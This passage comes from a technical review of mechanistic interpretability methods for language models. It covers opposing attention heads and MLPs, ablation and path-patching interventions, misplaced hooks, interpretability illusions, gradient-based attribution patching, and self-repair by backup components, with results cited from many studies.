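The readability of the truth signal peaked around the middle layers and then declined. Removing the MLPs from the three layers after the peak raised readability in all nine models tested, for example from 0.574 to 0.785 in TinyLlama-1.1B. This suggests the MLPs were erasing the signal, but part of the recovery can lie along a different direction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the MLPs raised readability from 0.712 to 0.815 when Vicidomini refitted the direction v after the ablation, but only to 0.757 along the original v.

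For a more direct test, Vicidomini split an MLP's write f into two parts,

f = (vᵀf)v + f⊥

where f⊥ is at right angles to v. Only the first part can change the projection onto v at the point where the MLP writes. Removing that part raised later readability in 17 of 18 interventions across six models, by 0.014 on average. As a control, Vicidomini removed the part of f along a random direction instead, which changed readability by −0.0001 on average and never by more than 0.001.

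The MLPs therefore do write against v, but this explains little of the decline, as Vicidomini acknowledges. The reported p-value of 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ probably overstates the certainty, because it treats the 18 interventions as independent although several come from the same model. The control also leaves an alternative explanation open, because it may have removed less as well as removing something different. A random direction in these models' streams, which have roughly two thousand dimensions, probably carries much less of f than v does.

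Removing f⊥ also affected later readability. In the layer after the peak, removing it lowered readability by 0.021 to 0.033 in three of the six models and had no effect or a slightly positive one in the others. Since f⊥ has no projection onto v, it can affect readability only if later components read it and write along v in response. A component that writes nothing into the shared subspace can therefore still affect what later components write there.

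Even the sign of an MLP's write along v depended on where Vicidomini estimated v. In one layer of Llama-3.2-3B, the MLP's write favoured true statements by 0.49 standard deviations when v came from the residual stream just after the write, but favoured false statements by 1.43 when v came from the stream just before it. The first estimate of v partly consisted of the write it was supposed to measure. A direction used to assign a sign to a write should therefore come from data that do not contain that write.

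All of this work used one dataset and models of at most about 3 billion parameters. It also leaves open whether the MLPs read the truth signal along v and erase it, or compute an opposing signal from other information in the stream.

### Heads that support and oppose an answer

Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied opposing attention heads in models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, asking whether all the heads that carry information about the task support the right answer. A function vector is a sum of head outputs that represents such a task. For instance, inserting the vector for antonyms can make a model produce antonyms without any examples.

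Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers from 0 to 7, each pair labelled A or B, followed by a fifth pair for the model to label. In the hierarchical family of tasks, the hidden rule was one of four comparisons, such as whether the two numbers sum to more than 7. In the modular family, it was whether their sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, depending on the prompt. Wang tested both families on Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, which gives six settings. The readout was the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label.

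To find heads that respond to the examples, Wang computed each head's direct logit attribution and subtracted the head's average attribution when the examples' labels were shuffled. This difference depends on which label goes with which pair. The candidates were the heads that passed a significance test on this difference and those with the largest absolute attributions, a total of 20 to 30 heads per setting.

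The second stage used pairs of prompts with the same final question but different rules. For each candidate, Wang intervened only on the head's direct route to the output and measured

d = average of (R_direct − R_other)/(R_original − R_other)

where R_original and R_other are the readouts on the two prompts and R_direct is the readout after the intervention. A positive d means that the head's contribution moves the readout towards its value on the original prompt. Wang left out pairs whose readouts differed by 0.5 or less, where the ratio would be unstable. Significant heads with d of at least 0.05 count as "writers" in Wang's terminology, and those with d of −0.05 or lower as "cancellers", though both kinds write to the stream. There were 54 writer and 27 canceller assignments across the six settings. A head that qualified in both families of the same model counts twice.

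Wang then kept the groups fixed and set their outputs to zero on 500 new prompts per setting. The first three columns of numbers give the change in the readout.

| Setting | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy without cancellers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6 | 61.4 |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6 | 60.0 |
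| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8 | 65.4 |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6 | 58.2 |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2 | 59.8 |

The signs from the second stage predicted the direction of every group effect. Removing the cancellers also raised accuracy in all six settings, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. But the models were not much better than guessing before this, and a gain of 2.4 points is 12 more correct answers out of 500. When Wang replaced the cancellers' outputs with their averages instead of zero, the readout still rose in every setting, but the change in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +7.4 points. The evidence that the cancellers oppose the correct label is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cause wrong answers.

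Unlike A, the cancellers mostly did not add a constant. In 20 of the 27 assignments, the content of the examples and the question accounted for more of the head's attribution than the formatting and the start-of-text token did. For the strongest canceller in each setting, Wang also shuffled the value vectors across positions while keeping the attention weights fixed. This removed 52 to 83 percent of the negative attribution.

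Cancellers could erase what the writers wrote or oppose it independently. Erasure was possible in 23 of the 27 assignments, where at least one writer sits in an earlier layer than the canceller. But under zero ablation, the joint effect never differed from the sum of the separate effects by more than 0.09, as would be expected if the opposition were mostly independent. The mean ablation results are less clear. In the hierarchical 1B setting, the separate effects sum to −0.17 while the joint effect is −0.34, a gap in the direction expected from erasure. Some cancellers may partly respond to writers, and a path intervention like the one in GELU-4L could test this.

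### Why the sign matters

Wang's data also show that ranking heads by effect size without regard to sign can mislead someone looking for the heads that carry out a task. For each setting, Wang listed the 20 heads with the largest absolute effects under mean ablation. On the hierarchical tasks, these lists contained 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. On the modular tasks, they contained 16 of the 27 writers and only 1 of the 13 cancellers. Most entries on the lists were heads in neither group, possibly because Wang ranked heads by total effects but assigned roles from direct effects.

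*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes that selecting connections by their signed scores, which drops the negative ones, gives a better-performing circuit (the subset of a model that supposedly carries out a task) but omits components that matter because they harm performance. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports a case of this in GPT-2 Small, where some heads lower the logit of the correct name in the repeated-name task. An automated search that maximised the difference between the names' logits missed these heads at every threshold. A search that tried to preserve the model's whole output distribution found them, but only at a low threshold that also admitted many other heads.

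A circuit meant to perform the task as well as possible can leave out the opposing components, while one meant to reproduce the model's behaviour, including its mistakes, needs them. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) uses signed scores for the first kind of circuit and absolute scores for the second. It also found that, across ten samples, 9.1 percent of the connections in GPT-2 and 6.5 percent of those in a Qwen model received both positive and negative scores. A score's sign therefore needs an uncertainty estimate, especially when the effect is small.

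A component with a negative effect on one measure can have a positive effect on another. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined the repeated-name task in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each model, the head whose ablation most weakened the preference for the correct name helps suppress the repeated name. Its write is negative for the repeated name's logit and positive for the readout. Signs can also change with the task. When Wang applied the groups from the 410M model to other prompts, removing the hierarchical cancellers lowered the logit of the correct antonym by 1.56, so the group supported the right answer on that task.

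### Groups with no net effect

In the 410M model on hierarchical rules, removing Wang's writers and cancellers together changed the average readout by just 0.002, although each group has an effect of more than 0.2 on its own. Testing only the combined group could wrongly suggest that these 14 heads do nothing. Removing all 14 did affect accuracy, which rose from 54.6 to 57.6 percent. An average effect of zero can result from increases on some prompts offsetting decreases on others. It can also depend on the type of ablation. When Wang replaced the heads' outputs with their averages instead of zeros, the joint effect in the same setting was −0.17, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.27 to −0.08.

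A single component can have almost no total effect for a similar reason. If E erased all of A's write instead of half, zeroing A would leave R unchanged, although A would still write 6 and any component between A and E could use it for another purpose. Conversely, a component can have a total effect without a direct one. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which studies sign errors in mathematical answers, reports that late heads in a Gemma model had zero direct attribution, but ablating them still changed the readout because they acted through later MLPs. The first stage of Wang's study could have missed heads like these.

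Kramár and colleagues examined three components that their gradient-based estimates had wrongly ranked as unimportant, to check that near-cancellation was the cause. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among components that had a direct effect. For A, the ratio is 2. To correct the estimates, they repeat the calculation while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, then average the absolute values. Blocking E's layer, for example, raises the estimate for A from 3 to 6. The method also takes absolute values before averaging over prompts, so that a component with opposite effects on different prompts does not appear inactive. The scores are therefore useful for finding components to test, but they do not indicate whether a component supports or opposes the answer.

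## Removing one component's write

Testing whether a component matters, as a ranking or gradient score can suggest, requires changing what it writes and rerunning the rest of the model. The change can apply to the component's whole output, only the part in the shared subspace, or only what a single reader receives. These interventions measure different effects, so their results for the same component can differ in size and even in sign.

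### Four ways to change a write

Each intervention begins with an ordinary run on a target prompt, which gives the original readout. The researcher then runs the same prompt again and intervenes once component i has computed its write cᵢ. In the table, cᵢ* is the write this component produced in a separate run on a contrast prompt.

| Intervention | What component i contributes instead of cᵢ | What stays fixed |
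|---|---|---|
| Ablate the whole component | zero, an average or a write from another input | the prompt and everything that does not depend on component i |
| Remove its part in the subspace | cᵢ − Pcᵢ | also the rest of its write |
| Swap that part | cᵢ − Pcᵢ + Pcᵢ* | also the rest of its write |
| Patch one path | cᵢ* for one chosen reader, cᵢ for all others | also what the other readers receive directly from component i |

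In the first three, every later component responds to the altered stream unless the researcher freezes it at its original output.

Ablating the whole component also removes whatever it wrote outside the subspace, so a fall in the readout could come from the loss of either part. Subspace removal leaves the outside part in place. For a single direction u, the researcher subtracts (uᵀcᵢ)u from the write before it joins the stream. Vicidomini used this method to test MLPs that write against a truth direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, apply the same operation to the activations inside an MLP and show that it is equivalent to an edit of the layer's weights. Similarly, if W is the component's output matrix, replacing W with W − PW removes the subspace part of its write on every prompt.

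Removal sets the component's part in the subspace to zero, which may be a value it never takes. Replacing that part with Pcᵢ*, which the component produced on the contrast prompt, avoids this. However, the component may never have produced Pcᵢ* together with the rest of cᵢ, and this combination can also cause problems.

The fourth intervention, path patching, comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who used it to work out how GPT-2 Small performs the repeated-name task. Changing what one reader receives from one attention head takes three steps:

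1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the contrast prompt, and store every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again with the chosen head's output replaced by its contrast value and all other heads held at their original outputs. Record the input that the reader receives.
3. Run the original prompt once more, giving the reader the recorded input and leaving everything else alone. Later components respond to whatever the reader now writes.

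Holding the other heads fixed in the second step keeps the change from reaching the reader through them. The MLPs still respond, so what Wang and colleagues call a direct effect is broader than the direct effect defined earlier. If the reader is the output layer, the second run already gives the altered readout. With contrast prompts that contained three unrelated names, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect along this path. Patching three of them sharply lowered the preference for the correct name, and patching two others raised it.

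Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their device is to give each path its own copy of the input. A network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and a residual stream computes

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

Here x appears four times, once for each path from input to output. To test whether f₁ uses what f₀ writes, one replaces x with a contrast input x* in one place only:

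f₁(f₀(x*) + x) + f₀(x) + x

If the output hardly changes, the path through f₀ to f₁ is unimportant on these inputs, but f₀ may still matter through its other path.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this to test an account of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current token last time. In that account, an induction head in the second layer reads two inputs directly from the token embeddings and a third from a first-layer head that records the previous token. The researchers kept only these paths into the induction heads of a two-layer model and fed unrelated text through all other paths. The account explained 28.2 percent of the heads' effect on the model's loss, where 0 is no better than assuming that the heads do not matter. A revised account, which also let the induction heads receive tokens through other first-layer heads, explained 48.6 percent.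 Ablating whole heads could not have exposed this gap, because the heads in the original account do matter and only some paths between them were missing.

### The interventions on the toy model

The table gives the effect of each intervention on a target prompt in the toy model.

| Intervention | Change in R for A | Change in R for B |
|---|---|---|
| Set the whole component to zero | −3 | −0.5 |
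| The same, with later components frozen | −6 | −2 |
| Remove only the part along u | −6 | −2 |
| Swap the whole component for its contrast value | 0 | −0.5 |
| Set to zero only what one reader receives (E from A, C from B) | +3 | +1.5 |

Removing B takes 2 away from the readout, but C writes 1.5 in response, so R falls by only 0.5. With C frozen, R falls by the full 2. The last row isolates C's response by removing B's write from C's input but not from the readout. C again writes 1.5, so R rises by 1.5. The direct effect of −2 and the effect of +1.5 through C add up to the total effect of −0.5.

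Removing only B's part along u also gives −2, which matches the direct effect. C's output does not change because C reads B's extra write in another direction, which remains. The match therefore depends on where C reads. In a real model, later components may read the shared subspace itself, and the removal would then change their outputs.

B's measured share of the difference between the two types of prompt also depends on the direction of the swap. Replacing B's contrast write with its target write on a contrast prompt raises R from 0 to 2, which reproduces the whole difference. The reverse swap removes only a quarter of it. The results differ because C compensates for a shortfall but not for a surplus.

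A common test of a direction is to project it out of the whole stream, replacing x with x − Px. This subtracts the embedding's part and every component's part together, whereas removing one component's write subtracts only the term Pcᵢ. If the toy model's stream loses its part along u just before the readout, R becomes −3 on both types of prompt. This shows that the subspace matters, but not that B is the component that distinguished the prompts, because any other four writes with the same sum would have produced the same fall. The result also depends on where the projection happens. If it comes after A and B have written but before C and E do, E still writes −3 into the emptied subspace and R drops to −6.

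### Hooks that miss the head

Researchers usually intervene with a hook, a function attached to some part of the network that can overwrite its output during a run. An attention head's write is awkward to reach this way, because in standard software the attention module returns only the sum of all its heads' writes. For the 12 heads of a layer in GPT-2 Small, that is

y = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + … + W₁₂r₁₂

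To remove head h, the hook has to set rₕ to zero before the multiplication, which leaves y − Wₕrₕ. A tempting mistake is to attach the hook to the module's output and set the hth block of 64 entries in y to zero. If Dₕ is the matrix that keeps those 64 entries and deletes the rest, this leaves

y − DₕW₁r₁ − DₕW₂r₂ − … − DₕW₁₂r₁₂

The misplaced hook removes a slice of every head's write and leaves most of head h's own write in place. Suppose two heads write (3, 1) and (1, 4) into a two-dimensional stream, for a total of (4, 5). Removing the first head should leave (1, 4), but the misplaced hook leaves (0, 5). It effectively ablates a subspace of the entire layer's output, along coordinates that have no special meaning in the residual stream. The code runs without an error because GPT-2 Small's stream has 768 dimensions, which divide exactly into 12 blocks of 64.

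In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found this mistake while auditing existing code and measured its consequences. Each prompt listed four words and repeated the first three, and GPT-2 Small had to supply the fourth. Huang ablated each of the model's 144 heads both ways on 100 prompts and recorded how much the log-probability of the right word fell. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. In the smaller DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001.

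Huang checks the input to the output matrix to confirm that the hook is in the right place, since a change in the model's output could also come from the misplaced hook. A correct hook sets one head's block of that input to zero and leaves the other blocks unchanged, and removing the hook restores the original output. The same precaution applies to neurons, because the hook has to change their activations before the MLP's output matrix combines them.

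### The replacement value

Even with a correctly placed hook, the measured effect depends on what the hook inserts in place of the component's write. The write can be split as cᵢ = m + δ, where m is its average over some set of inputs and δ is its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ. Component A, which writes the same value on every input, therefore has an effect of −3 under zero ablation and no effect under mean ablation.

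Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation because later components may rely on a component's average output as a fixed offset, and because zero ablation gave them noisy results. But an average preserves whatever the averaged inputs have in common. Averaging over ordinary prompts for the repeated-name task would have kept the information that one name occurs twice. They therefore averaged over prompts with three different names, separately for each sentence template so that the grammatical role of each position stayed the same.

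Mean ablation can also add information where there was none. If half of the toy model's prompts are target prompts and half are contrast prompts, B's average write is 1. Replacing B's write with this average lowers R by 0.25 on target prompts, after C responds, and raises R by 1 on contrast prompts.

In an informal experiment on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, the two methods changed a feature's activation in opposite directions. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe the stream as a combination of a few active features. It responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. Setting the output of head L12H3 to zero reduced the feature's activation by 57 percent, which suggests that the head drives it. Replacing the head's output with its average raised the activation by 7 percent.

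One explanation is that zero lies far outside the head's normal range and disrupts the model. Another is that the constant part of the head's output supports the feature. The mean ablation does not rule out a real connection, because the average came from the same prompts as the test, all of which contained a repetition. If the head signals that something has been repeated, the average would preserve that signal. Inserting the head's output from prompts without repetition would be a better test, but the experiment did not include this. The published code excerpt attaches its hook to the attention module's output, so the placement also needs checking before anyone relies on either number.

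Optimal ablation (Li and Janson, 2024) reduces the harm done by the inserted value, but replacing a write with a constant still cannot show which of its information the model uses. Testing that requires a replacement write from an input that differs in the information of interest.

### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

Swapping part of an activation can create a combination that the model never produces by itself. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate the consequences with a network that has one input x, three hidden units and one output y:

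h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, and the signal travels through h₃. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit's direction disconnected because the unit varies with the input but does not affect the output. They call the second unit's direction dormant because the unit could affect the output but is always zero.

Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, halfway between the two, and swap the part of h along v for its value on another input x′. The hidden units become

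((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is 2(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. With x = 1 and x′ = 5, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5. The patch succeeds completely, although h₃, which carries the signal in every ordinary run, still holds the old value. Variation in the disconnected unit has switched on the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the repeated-name task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about which of the two names comes first, and heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the layer 8 MLP, which sits between them. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. They searched the MLP's 3,072 neuron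 activations and the residual stream after layer 8, then tested the directions on new names and sentences.

The table gives the average percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100 means the average preference switched to the wrong name.

| Patched activation | Reduction in preference (%) |
|---|---|
| All neurons in the MLP | −8 |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7 |
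| Its part that the MLP's output matrix reads | 13.5 |
| Its part that the output matrix ignores | 0 |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7 |
| Its part that the main name-copying heads read | 127.5 |

The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so it ignores at least 2,304 dimensions of its input. The direction found in the MLP draws much of its effect from those dimensions. Patching the whole MLP, which inserts a combination of activations that the model does produce, slightly strengthened the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. Finding an effective direction in a component is therefore poor evidence that the component normally supplies the information.

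They consider the residual stream less vulnerable because all earlier writes at a position pass through it, so none can bypass the patch. A swap within one component's write lacks this protection. The same illusion can occur there if the chosen subspace combines a direction in which the component varies but no reader responds and a direction in which readers respond but the component does not vary. Choosing the subspace based on what the readers use, and also patching the whole component, guards against this.

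Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that such directions are common, but regard them as facts about how a network represents information, and they argue that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. Their example is h₃, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). The part of this direction that the output reads is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that part alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, only 20 percent of the full effect, so the test would flag h₃ as illusory.

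This calculation depends on scale. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45, but swapping the projection onto a direction requires a unit vector. After rescaling, the patch moves the output all the way to 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the algebra gives no loss at all. The test is still of no use in this network, because the illusory direction v passes it too. The network's single output depends on only one direction, so both candidates reduce to the same vector. GPT-2's MLP has hundreds of such directions, so the comparison is more informative there.

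Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the three-unit network are artificial, since rotating the hidden units would give v the role of h₃. In a transformer, a rotation with that effect would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream that bypasses them. Attributing an effect to a component requires keeping those two separate, so this point matters less for attribution than for the general question of what counts as a representation.

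The second dispute concerns the size of the effect. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2 percent of prompts, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a large percentage change in preference can be trivial. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one that shifts the preference by half is important even if it cannot change the answer alone.

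Wu and colleagues searched the layer-8 attention heads one at a time and found none whose direction changed the answer as intended on an appreciable share of prompts, although the layer's combined attention output did so on about 48 percent. Counting changed answers can therefore give every component a score of zero when they change the answer only when combined, so a graded readout is safer for attributing a shared write. The MLP's 46.7 percent effect is notable on that measure, but the −8 percent from the full patch shows that it does not describe the MLP's ordinary contribution.

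### Estimating patches from gradients

Patching every component separately is expensive, so researchers often estimate the effects first. Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, treats the model as linear around one run. Let g be the gradient of the readout with respect to the stream at the point where component i writes, that is, the rate at which R changes as each entry of the stream changes. The estimated effect of inserting the contrast write is

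(cᵢ* − cᵢ)ᵀg

Two forward runs give the writes and one backward run gives the gradients for all components. Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at each of 100 token positions in GPT-2 XL. Because the estimate is linear, it splits exactly into a part inside the shared subspace, (cᵢ* − cᵢ)ᵀPg, and a part outside it. The part inside estimates the effect of the subspace swap.

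The approximation works best for small changes. Nanda found that it worked decently for the outputs of single heads and badly for the whole residual stream at a position. It also fails when a later component's response curve is flat at the starting point, an error called saturation. In the toy model, for example, C writes nothing on a target prompt and is at the corner where its response begins, where the usual convention sets the slope to zero. The gradient therefore omits C, and the estimate for B is −2, although the actual patch gives −0.5.

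In attention, saturation more often makes an important component look negligible. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and one token's score is 8 higher than the other's, which gives it 99.97 percent of the attention. If a patch lowers that difference by 10, the token's share drops to 12 percent. The slope at the starting point is so small that the linear estimate predicts a drop of about a third of a percentage point.

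AtP*, the improved method from Kramár and colleagues, recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two more runs of the model. In a test on Pythia-12B, this change accounted for most of the reduction in missed components. The other frequent error occurs when direct and indirect effects cancel, and the remedy described earlier needs one extra backward pass per layer.

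Missed components are a more serious problem than false alarms. Kramár and colleagues rank components by estimated effect and patch the top ones in order, which exposes false alarms but leaves components near the bottom untested. To check for missed components, they patch random subsets of the remaining ones and use the results to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used both methods to find which components of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model influence its choice between short-term and long-term options. Their gradient method averages over several points between the two runs, which reduces saturation errors. Its scores peaked at layer 24, with a second peak across layers 31 to 35. They then used activation patching on 71 pairs of prompts,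 and the largest effects came from the attention in layer 24, the MLPs in layers 35 and 31, and the attention in layer 21.

Patching narrowed the second peak, which spans five layers, to two leading MLPs. Rios-Sialer and colleagues present the results as agreement between independent methods, and the design supports that reading better than it supports a claim that the estimates are accurate. The gradient scores came from simple two-option prompts, while the patching used prompts with explicit time horizons, so the two methods did not measure the same effects. Each of the four components is a whole layer's attention or MLP, so further patching would be needed to find which heads or neurons account for its effect.

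## Components that stand in for one another

When several components can do the same job, removing them one at a time can make all of them look unimportant. In the toy model, setting B's write to zero on a target prompt lowers the readout by 0.5, and doing the same to C changes nothing. Setting both to zero lowers the readout by 2, which is the whole difference between target and contrast prompts.

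Single ablations can mislead in this way for several reasons. C is a dormant backup that writes only when B falls short, but other backups are always active. If two components each write 2 and a reader responds fully to any total of at least 2, removing either component alone has no effect, although both writes are visible in an ordinary run. Even when no other component responds, the final normalisation can rescale what remains and partly compensate for the removal.

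### Self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this compensation as the total effect minus the direct effect:

self-repairᵢ = TEᵢ − DEᵢ

For B, self-repair is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5, which is what C writes in response. The direct effect keeps the scale σ from the ordinary run, while the total effect lets it change, so self-repair includes rescaling as well as the responses of later components. If the ablated component supported the answer, a positive value means the rest of the model made up for some of the loss, and a negative value means later components worked less well without the missing write.

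Positive self-repair does not require a backup. A's self-repair is −3 − (−6) = 3, because E has nothing left to erase.

McGrath and colleagues made the first broad measurements, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. In a 32-layer Chinchilla model, they ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time and recorded how much each later layer's direct contribution to the leading token's logit changed. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

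The response was most predictable at layer 23, where a linear fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance. Nearly all of the response there came from MLPs that erased less, so this case, the clearest in the study, resembles E more than C. The Chinchilla model shows self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suggested that models learn backups because of dropout.

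Ablating a whole layer is a large disturbance, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, using up to a million tokens of ordinary training text. For each head, they looked at the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly across heads and tokens. Sometimes the self-repair exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the ablation improved the prediction.

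In Pythia-1B, even heads in the last layer showed self-repair. No attention head or MLP comes after them in that model, so only the final normalisation can explain it. Removing a head's write usually lowers the scale σ, which enlarges what remains. In the earlier worked example, this rescaling offset 0.44 of an attribution of 1 without any response from another component. For one head in Pythia-160M, the scale fell on 91 percent of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation.

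It is less clear how much of self-repair comes from normalisation. Rushing and Nanda estimate in one place that normalisation makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, and in another that it accounts for up to around 30 percent of the self-repair, which is a smaller amount when the repair is partial. They treat the figure as a rough indication. They limited each token's fraction to between 0 and 100 percent, and replacing negative values with zero can inflate the average.

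A few neurons often account for much of the repair by MLPs. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one late head restored at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. But which neurons compensate depends on the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16 percent of tokens, so a list of backups compiled on one set of prompts may not apply to another.

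### Dormant backups and standing opposition

Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disagree in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that the components that appear to compensate were already opposing the ablated one, and that the ablation releases this opposition. They object that an ordinary ablation gives only one point on a curve, which is not enough to tell whether a component switches on or always responds in proportion to its input.

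They therefore varied the disturbance gradually. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these core neurons from their ordinary activation (λ = 1), through a midpoint (λ = 0), to their activation on a matched statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1). At each step they measured the contribution E of each later direction r to the verdict, and fitted a line:

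E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A negative γ_r means the direction contributes more as the core signal weakens. Of the 81 directions that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results halfway between them with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. In GPT-2 Small on the repeated-name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

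A component that wrote nothing until half the signal was removed would show a flat response followed by a rise. The fitted lines are evidence against such a component, but they do not rule out a backup like C, which writes nothing in the ordinary run. If B's write falls steadily from 2 to 0 on a target prompt, C's write rises by 0.75 for each unit lost, which is also a straight line. The bend in C's response is exactly at B's ordinary value, the edge of the tested range.

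Two other measurements can distinguish the cases. The first is the component's contribution at λ = 1, which is zero for a dormant backup and negative for a component already opposing the signal. Ahmad and colleagues report opposition at λ = 1 for an example direction in each of the four models. The second is the component's response to a signal stronger than usual. E would oppose A more strongly if A wrote more, whereas C would stay at zero if B wrote more than 2. Ahmad and colleagues did not test values of λ above 1, so they did not make this second comparison.

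Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 percent of the response to rescaling, far less than the 30 percent from the earlier study. The two figures come from different interventions. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the residual stream, but replacing a neuron's activation with its value on the opposite statement does not necessarily do so.

Removing components from a single model can both weaken the opposition from some heads and cause backup heads to take over. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from the prompt, one after another. The backup response grew, while the heads that normally suppress the copied answer almost stopped doing so. The paper then removed the retrieval heads' direct contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads. The backup heads barely responded, so losing that direct input cannot be what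 makes them take over. They may respond to changes in components between them and the retrieval heads.

### The interaction of two writers

Self-repair shows that something compensated for a lost component, but it does not identify what. Testing whether a particular pair can stand in for each other requires removing both. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

I_BC = TE_BC − (TE_B + TE_C) = −2 − (−0.5 + 0) = −1.5

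If two components support the answer, a negative interaction means that removing both lowers the metric by more than the two single ablations combined. The interaction is positive when each component is useless without the other. If removing either one lowers the metric by 2, and removing both also lowers it by 2, the interaction is −2 − (−2 − 2) = +2. The interaction is the same whether the components are removed or restored. If B and C both start out absent, restoring B alone adds 2, restoring C alone adds 1.5 and restoring both adds 2, so the interaction is again 2 − (2 + 1.5) = −1.5.

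The sign of an interaction is not enough to identify a backup. A and E have an interaction of −3 because E erases what A writes, but E cannot perform A's function.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied GPT-2 Small on the repeated-name task. The model preferred the correct name by 2.57 logits, and removing the three main heads that copy this name changed that preference by only 0.28. Removing those heads together with eight backups that Wang and colleagues had documented did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

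Testing every pair would take many runs and would miss interactions that appear only when three or more components are removed. Gong and colleagues instead remove the known main heads as a group. They ablate each remaining head twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. In the toy model, C's effect grows from 0 to −1.5 once B is removed, and this difference is their interaction. When the removed group contains several components, the change in a candidate's effect on the logits is the sum of its interactions of every order with the group.

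This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score computed from the intact model. Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in activation, gradient and the effect of ablating it alone, so no score built from those quantities can distinguish the two. After the main heads were removed, freezing the highest-ranked heads at their ordinary outputs sharply lowered the preference for the correct name, which supports the claim that these heads' responses cause the repair.

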